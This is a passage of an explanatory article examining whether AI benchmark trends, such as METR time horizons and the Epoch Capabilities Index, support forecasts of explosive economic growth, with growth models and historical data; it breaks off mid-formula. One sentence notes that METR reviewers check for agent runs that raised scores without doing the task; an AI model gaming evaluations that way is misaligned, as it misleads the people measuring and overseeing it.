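# Do AI capability trends support forecasts of economic transformation within a century?

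## What the forecasts claim and what they take for granted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosing an illness or planning an experiment. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A capability trend is the change over time in how well the best systems do on a fixed kind of test, and these trends have been steeply upward for several years. Some forecasters conclude that AI will change the economy more than all earlier technology did, while others look at much the same scores and expect an effect closer to that of the electric motor or the computer.

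Published forecasts vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists estimates by economists and AI researchers in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. Forecasters disagree partly because they expect different things of the technology, and partly because they use the same words to make different kinds of claim. Distinguishing these claims requires a few ideas from economics.

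### Output, productivity and the 2% record

Economists measure the size of an economy by its inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP divided by population is output per person, which roughly equals average income. Total output can grow for reasons that have little to do with new technology. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) therefore separates population growth and catch-up growth, in which poorer countries adopt methods that already exist elsewhere, from growth per person at the frontier, meaning the richest and most advanced countries. During catch-up, China and South Korea at times grew by more than 10% a year, as Besiroglu notes in *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate with Clancy. But copying can only bring a country up to the frontier, so the effect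 of inventions is best judged by growth at the frontier.

Output per person can rise simply because firms buy more machines, but this has diminishing returns. With the same workers and the same knowledge, each further machine adds less, until no worker is free to use the next one. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when the same people with the same amount of equipment produce more because of a better method or design, and economists usually use it to measure technological progress. In the standard models that Davidson reviewed, long-run growth in output per person depends on technology alone.

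Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor spread through the whole economy and changed how nearly everything else is made. Economic historians call such inventions general-purpose technologies, and AI is an obvious candidate to be the next.

Surprisingly, earlier technologies did not change the trend in US growth, according to passages from an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In the 1870s Thomas Edison was just beginning his experiments with electric light. Fifty years later electricity ran factories and cities, and after it came aircraft, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. A desktop computer now has some 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States, which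 usually stands in for the economic frontier, has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts it at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise. Nintil, a research blog, calculates average growth of 1.95% a year since 1870 and 1.76% since 1800. Trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*.

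This record covers only one country, and Davidson observes that growth elsewhere near the frontier has been less regular. The record also fits two different explanations. Even great inventions may make little difference to the growth rate, or growth might have slowed long ago without them, with each arriving in time to keep it at 2%. Jones allows for the second explanation in his lecture slides, where AI might be the latest idea that keeps the old rate going for a while longer. Nobody can observe an America without electricity, so the steady growth rate alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Extending the steady rate forward has worked well as a forecasting rule, as Jones says, but he also warns that growth theory gives reasons to expect both slower and faster growth than the rule implies.

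### Three meanings of "more change"

The claim that AI will change the economy more than all earlier technology did could be about amounts, proportions or the growth rate.

Measured in dollars, any doubling of income per person adds more than all earlier growth did, whatever its cause and however long it takes. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds $50,000, while all earlier growth added slightly less than that, because people had a small income before growth began. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. So if AI only kept American incomes on their past trend, they would rise by more dollars between now and the early 2060s than in all of history so far. An American in 1955 could have said the same about the following 35 years and been roughly right. In this sense, the claim comes true in almost any future where growth continues,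 with or without AI, and a steep capability trend is no evidence for it.

Matching past gains proportionally requires faster growth. To repeat within one century the 17-fold rise that took from 1870 to 2014, income per person would have to grow by about 2.9% a year. Counting from 1800, growth of 1.76% a year for two centuries produces a 33-fold rise, and matching that in one century would take about 3.5% a year. At 3.5%, income rises 31-fold in a hundred years, compared with 7.2-fold at 2%. Yet someone reading the quarterly figures would see an economy doing unusually well, decade after decade, rather than an explosion.

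If incomes would have risen 7.2-fold without AI, then AI accounts for a factor of a little over four in a 31-fold rise. For AI to contribute a factor of 17 on top of the old trend, growth would have to average about 4.9% for the whole century, well above any rate the most advanced economies have sustained.

The most disputed forecasts concern the growth rate itself. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add the condition that output must exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that recovery from a disaster does not count. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu requires growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least ten years. Clancy notes that ten years of 20% annual growth would raise output about as much as 90 years of 2% annual growth.

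| Growth per year | Time to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 | 31 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | about 250 billion |

The last figure in the table shows that a growth rate means little without a duration. No serious forecaster expects 30% growth for a century. Karnofsky argues that even 2% growth can't last forever, because after 8,200 years every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies of today's size. His argument leaves open how fast the economy could grow over the next hundred years. But a single decade at 30% would expand the economy as much as 130 years at 2%, which is nearly the entire period of American growth since Edison.

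A related forecast concerns the pace of discovery rather than economic growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed, with the Manhattan Project starting in October 1926 and the first bomb falling on Hiroshima three months later. If a century of discoveries brought the same income gains as before, fitting them into ten years would mean growth of about 22% a year. That is a large assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer simulation to speed up much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and a discovery adds nothing to GDP until someone builds and sells something based on it.

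A higher level of output is easy to confuse with a higher rate of growth. Suppose a technology makes every firm 20% more productive and takes ten years to spread. It adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. The country stays richer, by roughly nine years of ordinary growth, but its growth rate returns to 2%. Economists call this a level effect, and according to AI Frontiers, general-purpose technologies have mainly had level effects in the past. The same article confuses a ten-year total with a yearly rate when it describes a 25-fold difference between two sets of forecasts. Daron Acemoglu of MIT forecasts that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while in scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, GDP grows by up to 18% in a single year. On a yearly basis, the difference is more than two hundredfold.

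A single invention raises the growth rate only while it spreads, so the usual explanation for how growth could stay faster is more research. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* attributes today's faster growth, compared with that of two thousand years ago, to the effort that now goes into finding new ideas, with around 20 million people in research and development, and not to any single technology. AI that could do research would add to that effort, whereas a better engine is only one more discovery. Jones reasonably objects that earlier general-purpose technologies also took over parts of research, through better instruments and calculation, and growth stayed at 2%.

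### From rising scores to a transformed economy

A forecaster has to take four steps to get from a benchmark to any of the larger claims, though few forecasters write down all four.

1. The scores measure something whose rate of change has meaning.
2. The trend in the scores lasts long enough.
3. What the tests measure turns into the ability to do most of the work that people are now paid for.
4. Machines that do this work raise growth far above 2%.

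If AI scores rise from 40 to 50 one year and from 50 to 60 the next, progress was steady only if both ten-point gains represent the same amount of improvement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that measuring rates of change requires a scale with equal intervals, and that claims such as "ten times better" also require a true zero. Going from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius, for example, does not double the heat, because 0 degrees Celsius is not a true zero. The essay compares two measures of AI capability. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. The time horizon has risen exponentially and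 the index roughly linearly, but the essay treats them as essentially the same trend on two different scales. If that is right, the exponential shape depends at least as much on the choice of scale as on the AI systems.

The forecasts assume that the trend will last. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation behind leading AI systems has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Another ten years at that rate would increase it more than three million-fold, and somebody would have to pay for it. The forecasts also assume that progress on tests will carry over to jobs. AI Frontiers notes that AI systems pass medical licensing and bar exams while robots still have trouble folding laundry. Much paid work is more like folding laundry than taking an exam, or combines the two kinds of task.

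The final step, from capable AI to explosive growth, is purely a question of economics, and one can accept every earlier step and still reject it. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about this step, and both put numbers on their opinions. Besiroglu thinks it about 80% likely that AI able to match people at essentially all tasks will arrive this century, and gives a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI does the vast majority of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives about 52%, in line with the roughly even odds in his paper with Erdil. Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, even after firms have deployed such AI throughout the economy.

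A forecaster who is 80% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before, should be only 41% sure that all of them hold. If an early step fails, the trends may be poor evidence for the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, because machines might come to do most jobs in a way that no current benchmark tracks. In a shorter post for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he was working for, Davidson put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at about 20%, based on analogies with earlier technological developments rather than test scores.

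There are four main views of this chain. Erdil and Besiroglu, and more cautiously Davidson, accept every step and focus on the last. They argue that ordinary growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers across the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept every step but expect a different order of events. In their view, AI that does research would speed up the development of better AI, so the capability trend could steepen well before machines can do most other jobs. This is research feedback, and people often call its self-sustaining form an intelligence explosion.

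Jones accepts that AI is progressing rapidly and calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. But he argues that production needs many different tasks, and those that improve slowly, the weak links, hold back total output however fast the others improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model on this idea and found growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI may be able to do a job long before it is used to do it, because firms and institutions take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects transformative effects to unfold over decades.

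### What a century changes

Much of the public argument is about the next five or ten years, but the timing of AI's economic effects matters much less over a century. Suppose AI permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 4%. Incomes a century from now would be 42 times today's if the change came in ten years, 26 times if it came in 35 years, and seven times if it never came. A delay of 25 years would therefore make a large difference, but a much smaller one than whether the change comes at all.

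Some of the opponents disagree less over a longer horizon. Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and that effects that take thirty years instead of five can be just as large in the end. Narayanan and Kapoor may also have less to object to in a forecast that covers a century. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan's comments, with some hesitation, as allowing for systems very like human-level general AI within a few decades, which is well within that period.

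The record of 2% growth is also a weaker guide to the distant future. Davidson would rely on it for the near future, since its data are recent and good, but less for later dates, because growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. Growth could also slow, since slower population growth may mean fewer new researchers. Davidson gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so, and at least a 10% chance of explosive growth driven by AI. The right comparison for an AI-driven economy late in this century may therefore be growth slower than the trend of the last 150 years.

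Even over a century, the forecast depends on whether AI will ever do nearly all of the work. Jones and Tonetti modeled both possibilities in an earlier version of their paper. If every task is automated, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, meaning that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The date depends heavily on the assumptions. In the later version, if the entire economy behaved like the computer industry, this would happen around 2060. If people permanently keep some set of tasks, long-run growth slows down, however good the machines become at everything else.

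## The measured trends in AI capability

Researchers can measure how well AI systems do on tests, but no measurement today can show whether machines will eventually do nearly all paid work. The best records cover only a few years, and a single benchmark is usually informative for less time than that. Every system scores near zero while a test is new and hard, but a few years later every leading system may score near the top, so the test can no longer distinguish them. Researchers call this saturation. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two ways to address this problem, and many of the forecasts rely on them.

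### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first times people on each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable timings.

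An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run code and use other tools, then attempts the same tasks, six times each. A program scores the results, and reviewers look through suspicious runs for cases where the agent raised its score without doing the task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In symbols, the chance *p* that the agent completes a task of length *t* is

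*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

*h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8 on the same curve.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Its 80% horizon was just over one hour. A tenfold gap means that *b* is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. Because the curve is so flat, the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of around 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very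 short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, emphasizes this gap. He calls 50% a low bar and points out that unreliability has been the main weakness of these systems. He is right that few employers would accept a system that fails half the time. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. At the pace since 2023, it takes about 14 months to make up a tenfold gap. Requiring 80% reliability therefore delays any given milestone by a little over a year, which matters a lot for a forecast for 2028 but very little for one covering the next century. We don't know how long the delay would be at the reliability a hospital or a bank needs.

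A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of about two hours, roughly its 50% horizon at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length must also come from a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, however many the agent solves.

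The human hours are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code well might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Since 2019, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days, the same rate METR estimated before the revision. This trend uses METR's earlier estimates for the three oldest models. Since 2023 the doubling time has been about 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Since 2024 it has been 89 days, though that estimate is based on fewer models.

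These doubling times differ much more when expressed as yearly growth. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, one every 131 days by about 7, and one every 89 days by about 17. A forecast that "the trend continues" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which rate it assumes.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
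| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's January revision, the sixth from Lee, and the last from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The rows aren't entirely consistent, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. That may be why Lee, writing in April, lists GPT-5 at 3 hours.

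Some of the movement in these estimates comes from changes in the tasks used to test the models. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had human timings, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

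These weaknesses affect the individual horizons more than the growth rate. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two hundredfold in under three years, or one doubling every 138 days. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of thirteen, from 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate over the three years is still fairly well determined, because the doubling time would be 165 days at the bottom of that interval and 104 days at the top.

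*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a more careful reanalysis, supports the same conclusion. It allowed for errors in the human timings, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and mean that the true growth is faster than measured.

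### The suite runs out

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks hard enough for agents to fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. Lee sensibly concludes that the apparent speed-up that winter could have been real or a statistical artefact.

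In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert. So the last row of the table is best read as a lower bound.

Marcus thinks the alarm over this was misplaced because the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at an 80% success rate. That seems correct, but the stricter standard would help only for a limited time. The writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a length for which METR has many more tasks. At 131 days per doubling, that horizon would reach 16 hours in less than nine months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also doubts that the horizon at either success rate describes real work.

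METR released a replacement task suite in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and concluded that those abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The old suite's failure therefore reflects a limit of the test, and the newer results show no sign that progress stopped at 16 hours.

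Timing people on very long tasks is hard in practice because it means paying experts for weeks. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark tests AI on long tasks in a different way, by having it rebuild an existing program without seeing the source code. Even very large tasks can be scored automatically, by comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's.

Companies have also begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are well below what METR's horizons would suggest for tasks of that length, as expected for messier work. They also measure change less reliably, because the tasks were not fixed. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно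 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt, OpenAI warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids saturation by combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Early models may get middling scores on an easy test and zero on a hard one, while the latest models get nearly everything right on the easy test and middling scores on the hard one. Neither test alone is enough to compare the two generations. But some models in between get informative scores on both tests, and their results show how much harder the second test is. A statistical model estimates the capability of every AI system and the difficulty of every benchmark by finding the values that best reproduce all the observed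 scores.

The result is a score in points, on a scale whose unit and zero are both arbitrary, like those of degrees Celsius. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Epoch AI finds that the pace more than doubled with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They learn this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. The best models without this training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by 6 points a year.

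| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a somewhat smaller speed-up, of about 90%, and dated it to April 2024. That is five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed. The same analysis found that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, in October 2024, but by only 40%.

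The speed-up may also be narrower than a "general" index suggests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models have no access to external tools, showed no speed-up, but Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to rule out a speed-up. The evidence for faster progress is good in programming and mathematics but thin elsewhere, which matters more for a forecast about the whole economy than the exact number of points.

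At the start of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the index, 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about a point lower. By the middle of August the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the best model. That gap is well within the normal scatter, and new models are released at intervals rather than continuously. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists those two models as the new top scorers, although neither met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

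The index and the time horizon can be roughly converted into each other. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The rule comes from models that METR had already tested, so the two series were bound to agree approximately. Their agreement is a check on consistency and adds little independent evidence that either is right.

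People have nevertheless used such conversions to extend METR's chart past the point where its tasks ran out. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. The estimate may well be right, but it relies on a relationship that nobody has checked in that range.

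### Computing power

All of this progress came while the inputs were growing very quickly, mainly training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every five and a half months. At that rate, the compute used to train a leading model would have grown almost 80-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the measured time horizon grew 200-fold.

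Hours of task length and units of calculation have no common scale, so dividing one of these numbers by the other would not be meaningful. But the comparison does affect how to read the trends, because they were measured while companies spent far more each year and provide almost no information about what would happen if spending levelled off. A straight line on the ECI chart reflects both the technology and investors' budgets.

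Training compute explains only part of the rise in capability. Researchers also find methods that get more capability from the same amount of computation. At Anthropic, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

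Running the models also takes computing power, and it takes more when a reasoning model works on a problem for a long time or a researcher runs several agents at once. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. An agent that can do a task is not necessarily cheaper than a person, and neither the time horizon nor the ECI includes the price.

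### A result outside the test suites

The designers of every benchmark must already know the answers, or at least how to recognise them. Unsolved problems remove the need to know the answers, but not the need to recognise them. According to thezvi's weekly newsletter, in *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely the prime numbers keep to their average spacing.

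The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Google's AI has since produced mathematical proofs too.

A time horizon can't describe such a result, because there is no human completion time for a task no person had ever finished. The proof shows that the rise in scores reflects more than familiarity with exam-style questions, which a sceptic could still have disputed a year or two earlier. It doesn't show how often these systems can solve famous problems, because nobody has published a count of the ones on which they failed, and people chose the problem and took part in the work.

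Mathematics is also the field where work is easiest to check, and models did much worse on other kinds of work in the same month. One of METR's new tasks was to design a useful test of AI systems, which its own researchers do routinely. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

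## The case for explosive growth once machines can replace labour

Supporters of the main argument for explosive growth suppose that machines can do any job a person can, at lower cost, and ask what would happen to the economy. They make almost no use of test scores. In *The Duplicator*, part of a series on why this could be the most important century of all time, Karnofsky argues that if people could be copied instantly, the world economy could double every year or even every month, instead of every few decades, until it reached its limits. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, another essay in the series, extends the argument to people who exist as software. AI workers would be just as easy to copy. The economic analysis comes from Davidson and from Erdil and Besiroglu.

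### Why buying workers would speed up growth

If a country built a copy of every factory and office and staffed the copies with equally good workers, it would produce twice as much. It would not need new ideas to do so, because any number of factories can use the same methods at once, although each needs its own workers and machines. If the country also improved its methods, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

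Roodman (2020) gives a numerical example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much output to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

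| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Output if technology never improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

The third generation and the last column extend Roodman's example by the same rules. The economy doubles every generation if technology stays the same, which is fast but steady growth, whereas growth speeds up with each generation if technology improves.

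In this example, output buys more labour along with everything else. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because firms invest part of what they earn. Labour was also accumulable for most of history, since more food kept more people alive, and more people had more ideas. In the richer countries this stopped around 1880, when families began having fewer children even though incomes were rising. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number.

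Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising, which roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson thinks this balance best explains the steady 2% growth of the past century. It also implies that growth will slow as population growth does, unless something replaces the missing people, as AI could. If a company sold robots that did every job more cheaply than a person, firms could invest in workers as they now invest in machines. The old feedback between output and population would then start again, with robots taking the place of additional people.

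### The production function

Roodman's example leaves out the growing difficulty of research. Erdil and Besiroglu include it in a model where output *Y* depends on technology *A* and on *K*, which stands for everything that output can buy:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

After full automation, *K* includes the machine workers. If *β* is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. Technology improves with the amount *I* spent on research:

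growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

The larger *φ* is, the more each advance increases the difficulty of the next, and the larger *λ* is, the more progress extra research spending produces. Growth accelerates without limit if *λ*/*φ* + *β* is greater than 1.

The ratio *λ*/*φ* is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research spending goes up by 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the United States, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Suppose output rises by 10% and the country reinvests the same share as before. Research spending then also rises by 10%, which eventually improves technology by 3.2%. If output can buy both machines and workers, *K* rises by 10% too, and output grows by about 13%. This is more than the initial 10%, so the next round of growth is larger.

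If labour stays fixed instead, 10% more capital adds only 3% to output, because capital contributes about 30% of production. With the same 3.2% from technology, output rises by about 6%, and each further increase is smaller than the last. In this model, whether growth accelerates or dies away depends on whether money can buy labour.

With *λ*/*φ* at 0.32, the condition holds as long as *β* is above 0.68, so growth can still accelerate if scarce land or materials make each doubling of *K* somewhat less productive.

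Taken literally, the equations make output infinite on a particular date. The economist Robert Solow joked about the difference between claiming that a quantity will eventually pass every limit and claiming that it will do so before Christmas. Davidson replies that many good theories fail outside a certain range, and that this one would fail once the economy approached physical limits. Some related models also produce explosive growth without ever reaching infinity. The objection rules out the final stage of the acceleration but has little bearing on the stage at which growth passes 30%.

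Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could explode even if technology stood still, provided that AI workers were cheap. In their second model the country saves a share *s* of its output and invests it in ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

They put the cost per worker at about $15,000, based on current chip prices and a best guess that the human brain does 10^15 operations a second. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. But some estimates of the brain's speed are ten times higher. At $150,000 per worker, the country would have to save everything it produced.

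The $15,000 figure also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot, and adding one for every AI worker would push the required saving rate above 80%. Prices should fall, since the cost of computing has been halving every two and a half years and robots may get cheaper with mass production. Still, this second argument depends much more on prices than the first.

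Another difficulty is that when the population doubled in the past, the number of consumers doubled along with output, whereas extra AI workers would have to raise what each person consumes. That may be harder without new and better products. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this, but reply that most people could consume far more than they do now by living as the richest people in their country already do.

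Their third argument does not require continuing acceleration or complete automation. If machines did 90% of tasks, output could rise a hundredfold under middling assumptions, and if that took 17 years, growth would average about 31% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of the three arguments, partly because it depends on how much the remaining tasks, the weak links, limit total output.

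### Ten thousand years of growth

If growth accelerated while labour was accumulable, the long historical record should show it. Davidson puts the growth of world output at about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900. The first tenfold increase took around 6,000 years and the second took a few hundred. Davidson doesn't accept that 30% growth is impossible merely because it is unprecedented, since someone in 1750 would have been wrong to rule out 3% growth for the same reason.

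Researchers have been fitting curves to this record since at least 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to two thousand years of world population and found that their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking, and that date has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since roughly halved.

In 1993, Michael Kremer used population data going back a million years and found that larger populations had grown faster. He also compared five regions that had been cut off from one another for about ten thousand years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The chance of a random match is 1 in 120, although bigger regions may have had other advantages, such as a wider choice of crops and animals.

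Robin Hanson used output instead of population and described history as a few separate periods of growth, each much faster than the last. He extended the pattern to project a future period in which the economy would double in days.

The most thorough statistical treatment is by Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, who used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series begins with four million people living on $400 a year each. In simplified form, the model is

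growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + random shock

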